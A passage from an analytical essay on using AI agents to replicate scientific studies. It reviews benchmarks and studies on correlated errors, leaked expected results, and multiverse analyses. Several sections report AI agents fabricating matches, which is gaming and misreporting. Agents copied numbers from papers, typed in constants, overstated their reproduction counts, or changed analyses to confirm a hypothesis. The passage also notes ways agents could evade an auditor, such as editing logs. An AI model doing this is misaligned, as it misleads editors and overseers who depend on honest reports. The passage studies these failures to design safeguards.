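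Changing the method targets particular shared errors more directly. A replicator could solve the circle problem by trying many candidate circles instead of using a formula, and comparing the two answers would expose the bug. Different methods matter even when the code is new, because programs rely on the same libraries. In 2016 Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson showed that common software for brain imaging could produce false positives up to 70% of the time, when the nominal rate was 5%. A person or agent who re-ran a study with the same package and settings would have repeated its errors. But different methods can legitimately give different numbers, so the replicator can no longer rely on an exact match, and someone has to decide whether the gap matters.

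Repeating a test on new data avoids errors specific to the old data, such as mislabelled test questions. But if the replicator reuses a faulty scorer, the new data will show the same false gain, and the agreement between the two data sets will make the result look more convincing.

Human replicators are promising because they are trained differently from models and may notice errors that models share. None of the studies above measures how human and AI replication errors correlate, so the size of this benefit is unknown. The benefit is smaller if the researcher asks the same model to write the replication code, because the replication is then mostly another run of that model.

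### Human scientists share errors too

A defender of replacement can reply that human checks are not independent either. Researchers learn from the same textbooks, use the same software and read the same ambiguous papers. For three decades biologists reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, until Tjio and Levan counted 46 in 1956 with a better technique for spreading them out. Knight and Leveson also used human programmers in their experiment, and the programs they wrote separately often failed on the same inputs.

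In the missile experiments, the students' programs failed together about ten times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent. The agents' programs, taken as a whole, failed together about four times as often as expected. But the 13 agent programs written in Pascal, the language the students used, had 419 joint failures, where fewer than three would be expected. The ratio of actual to expected joint failures depends heavily on how often the programs fail at all, so neither comparison shows which group is more independent.

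*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from other research, and the comparison may be unfair. If an event that everyone thought unlikely happens, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, however independently they reasoned. Spiro also found that the models' biases resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, which would mean that models inherited some of people's errors. That finding is based on only five categories of question.

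The reply is right that a human replication can share the original's mistake. If Premise 3 requires full independence, it is false for people as well as for agents, and a fair comparison depends on which checker shares fewer of the errors that matter in a given paper. But replacement would also reduce the number of different checkers. Thousands of research groups have different habits, and one group's blind spot affects only the papers it checks. If a journal or a whole field relies on one agent, the agent's blind spot affects every paper, including those the same model helped to write. Discovering that blind spot requires a check that does not share it. Automation has an advantage after the discovery, because the organisers can correct the agent and re-check the whole literature.

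## Replicators that know the expected result

Premise 4 is that the replicator reports what it found, not what was expected. It can usually find the expected result in the paper. Suppose an agent reads that the invented training method reached 79%, then gets 76% from its own code. It can report the gap, keep changing defensible details until it gets 79%, or skip the work and write 79% in its report. If an agent often does either of the last two, its matches are weak evidence for the paper's result.

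The published result can leak into a check in four ways:

- The agent reads it in the paper, or in files that came with the code.
- The agent remembers it from training.
- The instructions push the agent to confirm it.
- The agent's training rewarded it for matching published results.

A leak is different from a shared error, which can occur even if the replicator never sees the original result.

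### Reading the answer in the paper

Alizadeh and colleagues tested what happens when an agent can read the paper. In their main experiment on SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Code and Codex got each study's code and data, but not its results or any identifying details. The researchers then repeated the experiment twice, first adding the published paper as a PDF, then adding both the PDF and a prompt that encouraged agreement.

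| What the agent got | Claude Code, all 221 tasks | Claude Code, 10 tasks with missing data | Codex, all 221 tasks | Codex, 10 tasks with missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, paper and confirming prompt | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

One of the ten tasks with missing data concerns a study of people who cheat on online surveys. The study had a German and an American sample, but the package contains only the German data. The agent has to give the share of American respondents who cheated at least once. The correct answer is "No Data", which the question offers as an option. Without the paper, both agents got all ten tasks right in every run. With the paper, Claude Code was wrong in 11 of its 30 attempts (three per task) and Codex in three. According to Alizadeh and colleagues,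 the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper.

Ten tasks are too few to measure the rate well, since all 11 wrong answers could come from four of them. But a drop this large from a perfect score is hard to attribute to chance. The failure is serious for a checker because an editor would have seen a match, even though the agent had no data to calculate the number it supplied.

Accuracy on the other 211 tasks rose from about 93% to 96% for Claude Code and from about 60% to 64% for Codex, which also left fewer tasks unanswered. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the paper helped Codex work out which files to run and in what order. That is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it. The benchmark includes these results only because the code reproduces the published numbers exactly, so an agent that copied every answer from the paper would score 100%.

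### Instructions to confirm

People who commission a replication can easily signal the answer they want, for instance by asking an agent to "verify that these results reproduce" instead of asking what the code produces. Alizadeh and colleagues tested a more explicit prompt, in which a project leader who wants to measure uncertainty tells the agent to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the paper's.

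The worry is specification search, where a replicator that knows the expected result tries different analyses until one produces it. Suppose the released code gives an effect of 0.12, which is not statistically significant, while the paper reports a significant effect of 0.18. An agent could add control variables, drop some participants or calculate the standard errors differently until it got a significant effect of 0.18. Each choice might be defensible, and the agent could describe the outcome as a successful reproduction. A robustness check involves many of the same analyses, but the replicator reports all of them.

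The agents also had the PDF in this test, so the prompt's effect should be measured against the results with the paper alone. On the tasks with missing data, Claude Code did no worse with the prompt, giving nine wrong answers instead of 11, but Codex went from three wrong answers to 12. Alizadeh and colleagues compare Claude Code's 70% with the prompt to its 100% without the paper, so they attribute a drop to the prompt that the paper alone had already produced.

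Codex did much better on the other tasks with the confirming prompt. It left 0.5% of all tasks unanswered, compared with 12.2% when it had the paper and an ordinary prompt. Pressure to reach a known result may keep a weaker agent working through errors that would otherwise make it give up, though copying that result would produce the same scores.

The experiment was motivated by cases where the code's output disagrees with the paper, such as 0.12 instead of a published 0.18, but none of its tasks include such a case. The results show that agents sometimes supply numbers without data, but not how often they would change an analysis to match the paper. Earlier research that Alizadeh and colleagues cite found that coding agents usually behave consistently under ordinary prompts, but that their behaviour can change when a prompt presents trying different specifications as a legitimate way to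 explore the data.

### Remembering the answer

Withholding the paper doesn't help if the model has memorised it. Memory seems to have made little difference on SocSci-Repro-Bench, where the agents did about as well on papers published after their training data ended as on earlier ones. For 92.6% of the papers, Codex answered "unknown" when asked for the authors, journal and year, yet it got 62.1% of the tasks right, so it is very unlikely to have recalled most of those answers.

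The older benchmark CORE-Bench gives more cause for concern, because it leaves titles and authors' names in the files. Both agents got all 54 of its social-science tasks right. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed the identifying details, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. They conclude that the agents had been retrieving some answers instead of computing them. Codex answered all the original tasks but produced no answer for 16.7% of the anonymised ones. This fits their explanation, since a paper's title shouldn't make its code easier to run. But names often appear in file paths, and editing those paths can break code, which may account for part of the drop.

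Kohler and colleagues looked for the same problem in reimplementation. They compared their agents' performance on five *Economic Journal* papers published before August 2025, when the models' training data ended, and five published afterwards. The agents did slightly better on the later papers, but the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison of ten papers could have detected only a large effect.

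The risk that a model has memorized a paper's result is lowest when an editor sends an agent a new manuscript, provided no preprint appeared before the model's training data ended. It is highest in mass re-runs of older, well-known papers.

### Rewards for matching

Training can also bias an agent toward agreement with the published result. The simplest way to score a replication during reinforcement learning is by how close its result is to the original. An agent trained on that score alone would learn to produce the published result by any means the scorer doesn't detect.

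Falck and colleagues took several precautions against this when they trained Faraday. The agent works from a copy of the paper with the target figure blacked out, and it doesn't see the scoring rubric during training. The model that writes the rubric doesn't see the figure either, which keeps the rubric focused on the paper's claim rather than on details such as axis ranges. The judge does see the original figure, but resemblance to it is only one of the five scores the judge averages.

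Even so, two of the five scores favour agreement with the original paper. A flawless, honest replication of an incorrect paper could get full marks for implementing the method, using its computing time well and behaving honestly, but almost nothing for resembling the original figure or supporting the paper's claim. Its total would be about 0.6, whereas the same work on a correct paper could earn 1.0. Faraday also trained on well-known papers, most of which presumably hold up, so its training included few cases where it should have disagreed. Testing whether this made it less likely to disagree would require papers with known errors. The ICML reproduction challenge avoided this scoring bias by giving a falsified claim the same two points as a verified one.

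Blacking out the figure doesn't fully hide the result either, because the agent still has the rest of the paper and internet access. The honesty score therefore has to discourage it from looking the answer up.

### Hiding the results from the agent

Kohler and colleagues designed their procedure to keep the results away from the agent. In early versions the agents could see them, and often copied them. The final procedure works as follows:

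1. A language model reads the paper and describes its methods, including the data, the filters, the variables and the regression formulas. Its instructions forbid it to include numerical results or conclusions, and the researchers check the table descriptions for stray numerals.
2. A model copies the paper's results tables into a structured format. The system then deletes every value and every star that marks statistical significance. The row and column labels remain, so the agent knows what to calculate.
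3. A model picks out the data files that the analysis needs, in the least processed version available.
4. The agent works in a folder that contains only its instructions, the description of the methods, the blank tables and a link to the data. It may not open files elsewhere or look for the paper online.
5. After the run, a program lists every file path and web address in the agent's record and marks the forbidden ones. A language model reviews the record too. The researchers inspect suspicious runs themselves and repeat any in which results leaked.
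6. Another model reads the agent's scripts and looks for results that the agent typed in as numbers instead of computing them from the data.

The last two steps matter because the original paper and code stayed on the same machine, and some agent programs allowed only partial restrictions on web access. The check for typed-in numbers passed 293 runs and flagged 42. On a scale from 0 to 5, the flagged runs had an average grade of 2.55, compared with 3.03 for the clean runs. If the agents had typed in leaked results, their grades should have been higher, so the typed-in numbers were more likely guesses or placeholders.

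Physicists have used a similar precaution, called blind analysis, for decades. The team that measured the muon's magnetism at Fermilab, for example, did not know the exact frequency of its clock until it had settled the analysis, so nobody could steer the result towards an expected value.

Re-execution is harder to blind because replication packages often include result files. Alizadeh and colleagues deleted these files from the 54 packages in SocSci-Repro-Bench, and three research assistants removed identifying information by hand. Claude Code then scanned the packages and found more names in folder paths and links. Blinding re-execution for thousands of papers would require automating this cleaning and checking that it worked.

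### Tracing each number to a run

In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues tell the agent the target value and rely on an LLM judge, which they call the auditor, to check afterwards how the agent arrived at its answer.

The auditor treats every claim in the agent's report as unverified. For each number, it looks for the command that produced it and checks whether that command used the right model, data, test split and scale. If the records don't contain enough information to tell, the auditor writes its own scoring script and recomputes the metric from the saved outputs. In the invented study, it could rescore the 500 saved answers.

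The auditor labels each violation by severity, and program code overrides the auditor's proposed score with zero if any violation is serious. Serious violations include repeating a number from the paper, typing a constant into a script and reporting some other quantity in place of the target. The same code prevents a run from counting as reproduced if the auditor found no evidence that anything ran. An agent that honestly reports a near miss can score 7 out of 10, so it has little to gain by fabricating a match if the auditor is likely to catch it. The auditor gave zero to 55 of the 396 runs that started, for integrity breaches of all kinds.

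Tracing also corrects agents that undercount their reproductions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27, whereas MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the auditor confirmed 10.

This method depends on reliable records, because the auditor never repeats the experiment. The logs sat in a folder that the agents could edit, and Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could have rewritten them without being detected. Storing a second copy where the agents can't reach it would easily fix this.

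A number from a real run of the right experiment can also mislead. Suppose a reported result is wrong, but random variation gives each training run a 10% chance of landing within the tolerance. An agent that knows the target could train up to five times and stop at the first match, raising its false-match rate to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. To catch this, the auditor has to look for discarded runs, or the organiser has to fix the number of runs in advance and require the agent to report them all.

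### How far to trust the judge

The auditor's verdicts agreed with those of RECLAIM's three human graders at an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the auditor's accepted runs that the graders also accepted with the share of the graders' accepted runs that the auditor also accepted. The auditor accepted 73 runs. If the graders had also accepted 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that both accepted the same 60 runs and each accepted 13 that the other rejected.

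The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number, because an auditor that is too lenient produces false matches, while one that is too strict mostly produces extra work. F1 doesn't distinguish between these errors. It would be 0.82 if people had accepted only 51 runs, all among the auditor's 73, in which case the auditor passed 22 runs that a person would have failed. It would also be 0.82 if people had accepted all 73 and another 32 that the auditor missed.

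Human grades are an imperfect standard too. Only one person graded each run, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. In a smaller exercise by Kohler and colleagues, two people judged whether a model had correctly identified the source of 27 discrepancies between an agent's tables and the originals. They gave the same answer for only 13, partly because one of them chose "unsure" more often.

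The choice of judge can also change the outcome. Kohler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to decide where discrepancies came from, then repeated this step for 334 of them with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent that wrote the code, and Claude attributed 44.6%. The gap was about the same for code from GPT models as for code from most other models, so there was no clear sign that GPT-5.4 favoured its own family. Tracing a number to a command is a more factual task than deciding what caused a discrepancy, so RECLAIM's verdicts may depend less on the choice of judge, but testing this would require a second auditor.

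A model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the agent it is checking. It also has the expected result, which could make it more likely to accept a doubtful match. Kohler and colleagues avoid this in their main comparison by using a program to check the filled-in tables against the originals cell by cell. This works only if the result is a number with a fixed place in a table, and a model still has to copy the original tables correctly. When the researchers checked 24 tables by hand, they found only occasional small errors, all in tables printed sideways or across several pages.

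### What an agent loses when the results are hidden

Published numbers also help an honest replicator find its own mistakes. When successful agents on RECLAIM had to rebuild a method, they checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before they spent computing time on it.

Hiding every published number from agents causes some false failures. In Kohler and colleagues' study, some of the agents' coefficients were wildly different from the originals, and an informal inspection suggested that most of these differences came from units. For example, a paper might report dollars where its data is in cents. An agent that could see one published value would probably notice that its own was 100 times too large. Vaguer descriptions of the methods may also hurt. With them, the agents' grades on ten papers fell by about a third of a grade, though this was within the normal variation between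 runs.

A reasonable compromise is to hide the target and reveal other numbers. In the invented study, the organiser could give the agent the 75% baseline and withhold the 79%. The ordinary model leaves few answers blank, so a correct scorer would also give about 75%. The agent could then confirm that its code works without being pushed towards the paper's faulty scorer. This would fail if the bug also inflated the baseline. An agent with a correct scorer would see a mismatch, assume the mistake was its own, and might change its code until it reproduced the bug. The organiser could reduce this risk by asking for a blind result first, then letting the agent read the paper and explain any difference, and recording both results.

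With precautions like these, premise 4 is reasonable for reimplementation. It is not safe to assume when the agent gets the whole paper and nobody checks its report, which is also the cheapest arrangement. A replicator with a stake in the outcome would need stronger safeguards, because it would have a reason to work around these.

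## What human scrutiny finds that a re-run does not

A re-run only establishes whether a procedure produces a certain number. People who check a claim can also ask whether the number measures the right thing, whether the comparison is fair and whether the conclusion follows from the result. A study can fail any of these checks and still reproduce perfectly, which contradicts premise 5, that a re-run covers what people would check.

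### Wrong conclusions that reproduce

Suppose the invented study contains no typo, bug or lucky draw, and its authors conclude that their training method makes models better at reasoning. At least four other faults could make that conclusion wrong.

The training data for the new method might include 80 of the 500 test questions, along with their answers. The new model has memorised these and gets all 80 right, while the ordinary model, which never saw them, gets 60. Each model gets 315 of the other 420 questions right. Overall, the new model scores 79% and the ordinary model 75%, and the leak accounts for the whole difference. A re-run that trains on the same data will repeat the leak and also get 79%.

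The study might also lack a control. If the new method trains the model for twice as long, the authors should have trained the ordinary model for that long too. Perhaps it would also have reached 79%, which would refute the claim. A re-run would confirm the published numbers but miss this problem, because it would repeat only the experiments the authors ran.

Or the questions might not measure reasoning. If they are multiple-choice and the right option is usually the longest, a model can get 20 more right by learning to pick long options when it is unsure. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found a similar flaw in a popular test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 67% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

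A study can also conclude more than its results support. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had agents re-analyse 20 studies based on a US cancer registry. One study found that a rare melanoma of the head and neck was becoming more common, and attributed the rise mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity, based on separate significance tests for nasal and other tumours. The finding reproduced, but when an agent compared the two trends directly, both were rising and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.46). Separate tests can easily mislead in this way. For example, if trends of 2.0 and 1.5 each have a standard error of 0.9, only the first is significant, but the difference of 0.5 is well below its own standard error of about 1.3.

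### What a wider automated check could reach

An agent could look for all four faults if someone asked it to do more than repeat the study, but each extra test has its own requirement.

| Fault | A test that could expose it | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | Search the data for the questions | The training data |
| Missing control | Train the ordinary model for as long as the new one | Computing time |
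| Questions that don't measure reasoning | Show the model only the answer options | A suspicion that the options give the answer away |
| Inference that goes beyond the result | Test the difference directly | The original data |

Other faults leave no trace in the materials. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, point out that even a broad automated assessment cannot recover decisions that nobody recorded during data collection. It also cannot establish that a measure captures the intended concept, or that an effect exists outside the study's design. If interviewers skipped households that were slow to answer the door without recording it, for example, the released data may look complete.

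Results based on invented data also reproduce, although the data sometimes contains signs of fabrication. In 2021 the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the car-mileage data in a 2012 study of honesty. The reported distances were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none above that, a pattern that real driving doesn't produce. Re-running the study's analysis would not have revealed this, but a program that checked the distribution could have flagged it.

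Agents have a clear advantage over a referee because they can read all the code. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that links each analytic decision in a script to any sentence in the write-up that mentions it. A person reading only the manuscript could not know about the decisions that have no matching sentence. The system builds its list of decisions from the code because prepared checklists miss too many. In an earlier study with AI analysts, about a third of the 1,120 items the researchers recovered did not fit their checklist.

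### 150 agents on one market dataset

Researchers have tested wider automated checks most thoroughly on analytic choices. Gao and Xiao first measured how much agents disagree when they make these choices themselves. They followed the design of a human study in which 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses on the same market data, work that took about 27 person-years.

Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6) ten years of trades and quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent had to estimate the yearly change in six market properties, such as trading volume and volatility. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents worked in isolation because in trial runs they had found and copied each other's results.

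The agents disagreed widely, often because of a single choice. Those that measured volume in dollars found it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it fell by 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance between the agents' estimates for volume. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice it spanned no more than 0.25. For market efficiency, the median estimate was +1.6% a year among agents that used only the size of the correlation between successive price changes, and −0.6% among those that kept its sign. Other disagreements were harder to trace to a single choice. For one measure of trading costs, the most important choice explained only 14% of the variance.

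Both answers about volume can be correct, because the fund's share price rose over the decade, so fewer shares could be worth more dollars. Re-running either analysis would reproduce its answer but would not show that the direction of the result depends on whether "volume" means shares or dollars. The reported margins of error would not show this either. For four of the six hypotheses, the spread between agents was more than three times the typical agent's standard error.

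The agents also tried fewer approaches than the human teams. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams chose. The instructions, which specified an average change per year, may have contributed to this. Choices also varied sharply by model. On market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of measures and every Opus agent used another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. An editor who relied on Codex alone would have seen near-unanimous agreement that volume had fallen.

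In the second stage, AI reviewers commented on each agent's report and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of estimates barely moved. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the agents moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

After the agents read the five highest-rated reports, the spread within the measures they converged on fell by 80% to 99%, but mostly because they imitated what they had read. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. No analytic reason could justify both switches. If an organiser lets replicators read each other's conclusions, their agreement may therefore be very weak evidence.

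### Ten published papers and 1,755 specifications

Most of the 150 agents rediscovered the same few choices. Gao and Xiao's second system is cheaper to run because one agent lists the choices, another decides which are acceptable, and a program then runs every combination. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis and each combination a specification.

Gao and Xiao used AI agents to reanalyze ten papers with released data and code from a leading management journal. A person first confirms which result is the headline estimate, and an agent then reproduces it. Another agent lists the options for every choice in the analysis, 138 to 266 per paper. An independent agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and decides how to test for significance before anyone has seen an estimate. After the analysis code has run, another agent reviews it, and serious errors block the results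 until someone fixes them. The median cost was $56 per paper.

All ten papers passed the reproduction check, so a checker who stopped there would have approved all of them. The wider analysis found differences among them. The table shows six of the ten.

| Paper | Specifications with the published direction | Specifications that were also significant | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | Held in every specification with the authors' preferred model |
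| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is real in direction but about half the published size |
| J | 93% | 47% | The "effect" appears before the treatment |
| C | 95% | 3% | The published significance test overstates the evidence |
| H | 77% | 0% | The method finds most of the effect even when there is none |
| E | 22% | 0% | The result comes from a faulty comparison group |

Paper C studied a policy that applied to whole areas, but its significance test counted smaller units within each area as independent observations. When the agents counted each area as one unit, the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. In Paper E, the published effect came entirely from comparing newly treated groups with groups that had already been treated.

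Paper H was missing a control. The researchers had assigned the treatment at random, so the agents could redraw the assignment, leaving no real effect to find, and re-run the analysis. The paper's method still found an average effect about four-fifths as large as the published one. Paper J shows that a result can hold in many specifications and still mislead. Its result was significant in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also found an effect before the treatment took place.

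The assessment also tested the papers' claims about their own robustness, and in five of the ten papers an explicit assurance did not hold up on the paper's own data. Three papers stated that a particular choice made no material difference. One said its results did not change with a stricter significance test, but every headline estimate lost significance. Another said its results were similar without a certain group of treated units, but the estimate fell to zero. In the third, the result depended on how the authors defined the outcome. The other two papers gave misleading accounts of diagnostic tests. A referee who read only the manuscripts could not have discovered any of this.

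A low share of significant specifications doesn't prove that a conclusion is false. If an alternative specification drops a quarter of the sample, a result that was two standard errors from zero falls to about 1.7 standard errors, even if the estimate itself doesn't change, and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Gao and Xiao did not choose the ten papers at random, and they say the sample is too small to estimate how often the method raises a false alarm.

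### Deciding which alternatives are defensible

The results depend on which specifications the agents accept, and this is the least reliable part of the method. Gao and Xiao had another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the whole assessment, and it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the disagreements were about which significance test to use. On Paper H, no specifications were significant under one model's choice of test, while 38% were significant under the other's. On Paper I, the results differed because GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed a control that the original assessment had applied throughout. It found 46% of specifications significant, where the original found 10%.

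Scaling up does not remove this dependence. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) extended the method to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, such as changes in state law that affected some firms and not others. The agents estimated 62,409 specifications. On average, 68% matched the published direction, but only 25% were also significant at the 10% level. For one paper in six, whether the claim held depended on a single choice. The agents also identified the choices that most threatened each claim, and the original authors had not mentioned 42% of them.

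The 25% partly reflects how well the agents rebuilt the studies. They found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers. For the rest, they used newer versions of the original databases or substitutes. They reproduced 15 of 18 main estimates when they had the authors' materials, but only 39% when they didn't. The fairest figures come from papers whose main estimate they reproduced. The claim held there in 81% of cases under the authors' own specification, in 64% of specifications with one choice changed, and in 47% with three or more changed. Published conclusions seem to depend on the authors' choices, though less than a reader would conclude from the 25% alone.

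A specialist may also reject an alternative that agents consider reasonable. In the cancer-registry study, Liu and colleagues' agents reported major problems with 55 of the 579 findings they had fully reproduced. A co-author with medical expertise examined ten of the most serious cases. In two, the agents' alternative was probably worse than the original choice. Seven offered only limited qualifications, and one, the nasal-tumour comparison, needed further review.

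In one rejected alternative, for a study of bone cancer survival, an agent replaced the registry's category for bone tumours with a list of codes for where in the body each tumour began. This added 3,974 records and reversed the study's conclusion that survival had not significantly improved. The expert saw that the new records changed which disease the study was about. The code ran correctly and the alternative looked reasonable, so someone who didn't know the registry could easily have accepted it. Ten cases and one expert are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and nobody examined the 524 findings that the agents had not flagged.

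### Selecting results and stretching conclusions

Checking one analysis at a time can also miss how its authors chose it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. They used four models and five sets of instructions, which ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to encouraging the agent to search for support. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results.

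The results of the runs that passed still differed, sometimes in the direction of the effect, and depended on the instructions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. Merely telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made much less difference.

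When analyses are easy to run, selective reporting becomes easier, and re-runs do not detect it. Suppose that 20% of the valid analyses of a question support a hypothesis. Someone who commissions ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one that does, and can publish it alone. The published analysis will reproduce, and an auditor who examines it will find nothing wrong. To detect the selection, a checker needs the discarded runs or a multiverse analysis. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the prompts they gave to AI analysts as well as the code and data.

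The conclusion can also change while the estimates stay the same. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used a question that 73 human teams had already studied: whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each with neutral instructions, then again with an instruction to try defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

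| Agent and instructions | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that concluded in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirming | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirming | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but its conclusions reversed, mainly because it dropped its own rules. With neutral instructions, half of its reports quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the confirming instructions, only two of 20 did. Re-running the code from these reports would reproduce every estimate but would not reveal that the conclusion was unjustified.

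Unsupported conclusions are easier to fix than most faults, because an organiser can require a decision rule before the analysis begins and have a program apply it. They are also not unique to AI. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. The AI agents were less biased than people in one respect. Telling them that they believed immigration reduces support for social policies did not shift their estimates, whereas human teams with anti-immigration views had produced slightly more negative ones.

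### Human, AI-assisted and AI-led teams compared

The most direct comparison of people and AI as checkers is a randomised trial, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026; first released as a working paper in 2025). It assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social-science paper, look for errors, and propose two new robustness checks. The organisers used 12 papers, and every event included some with coding errors that the organisers knew about but had not made public.

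Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves and had to do everything through ChatGPT.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
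| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the claim, such as a wrongly constructed variable. Reproducing a result is evidently a different task from noticing what is wrong with it, and access to AI may have drawn attention away from the second task. The trial doesn't establish that explanation. If relying on ChatGPT had caused the difference, the teams that used it most should have found the fewest errors, but they found slightly, though not significantly, more.

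These results are old by AI standards. The events took place between February and November 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window rather than as independent agents. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as a lower bound. Claude Code has since completed 93.4% of the tasks on SocSci-Repro-Bench correctly without human help, so the gap in reproduction has probably closed for papers with complete materials.

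The gap in finding errors may have narrowed too, but the evidence is less direct. Nobody appears to have repeated the randomised trial with current agents. The immigration study is a later comparison with human teams, but it compares how they analyse data rather than how they find errors. In July 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott reported a 99% detection rate on papers with one planted error, which suggests a large improvement, though on known kinds of error. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test in which automated verifiers caught nearly all the planted execution failures when they had the logs, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code.

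Some proposed improvements would help automated systems reproduce results but do little to help them detect errors. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) notes that the AI-led teams were especially poor at spotting conceptually flawed code that mishandled data. Its own system addresses this by running code and revising it until the output matches the published results. This will catch many of the replicator's mistakes, but if the published number came from flawed data handling, the system will stop once it reproduces the flaw.

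### Faults that people miss too

The BMJ trial showed that human scrutiny is not a high standard, and reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly with one another. In Gao and Xiao's ten papers, peer reviewers had let through five assurances of robustness that the data contradicted. The agents' robustness checks went well beyond the reviewers'.

Agents can also catch subtle errors in each other's work. Across the ten assessments, the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had presented an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. In another, an agent had designed a placebo test, which should find no effect, in a way that let the real effect contaminate it. Both tests would have produced plausible numbers. Gao and Xiao report that the reviewing agents caught these problems before people reviewed the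 same files.

This is good evidence that agents can find substantive faults, but it doesn't show that people would have missed them, because the people checked after the agents did. The errors also came from other agents. In the larger study of 324 papers, the first round of code review found critical errors in 49 papers, and the agents fixed all of them. At the end, however, 69 papers had unresolved problems that the reviewing agents rated as serious. Because agents' errors are correlated, a person can be useful even if they find fewer errors in total.

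### Skill, accountability and the choice of question

Much of what people now contribute is skill that agents may acquire. Recognising that a list of tumour codes includes a different disease requires knowledge of cancer registries, which manuals provide. Agents can also learn to think of a placebo test, search for leaked test questions and notice when a conclusion goes beyond its evidence, and they already do each of these some of the time. Nothing in the studies above suggests a permanent limit on these abilities.

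The need for accountability doesn't depend on how accurate the checker is. If an automated check wrongly accuses an author of an error, someone has to hear the objection, correct the record and answer for the damage. Gao and Xiao propose letting authors see and challenge an assessment before publication. Dong and colleagues describe earlier research in which agents found discrepancies, and authors then confirmed them and repaired their code. A journal could meet this need by making an editor responsible for the verdict, without having that editor repeat the analysis. But the editor would need enough time and expertise to overrule the agent, or the responsibility would be a formality.

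Deciding what is worth knowing also takes more than skill. An agent can report that dollar volume rose while share volume fell, but which one matters depends on why someone asked. A regulator worried about the money at risk and a researcher studying how often shares change hands may reasonably choose differently. Whether 500 questions are a good test likewise depends on which ability a company or the public cares about. Agents can explain the options and even recommend one, but people have to decide what they want to learn from the research.

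Balaji and colleagues' system shows people which choices the analyses disagree on but hides how each option would change the result, so that they can judge the options on their merits. Judging options this way takes far less time than re-analysing a study.

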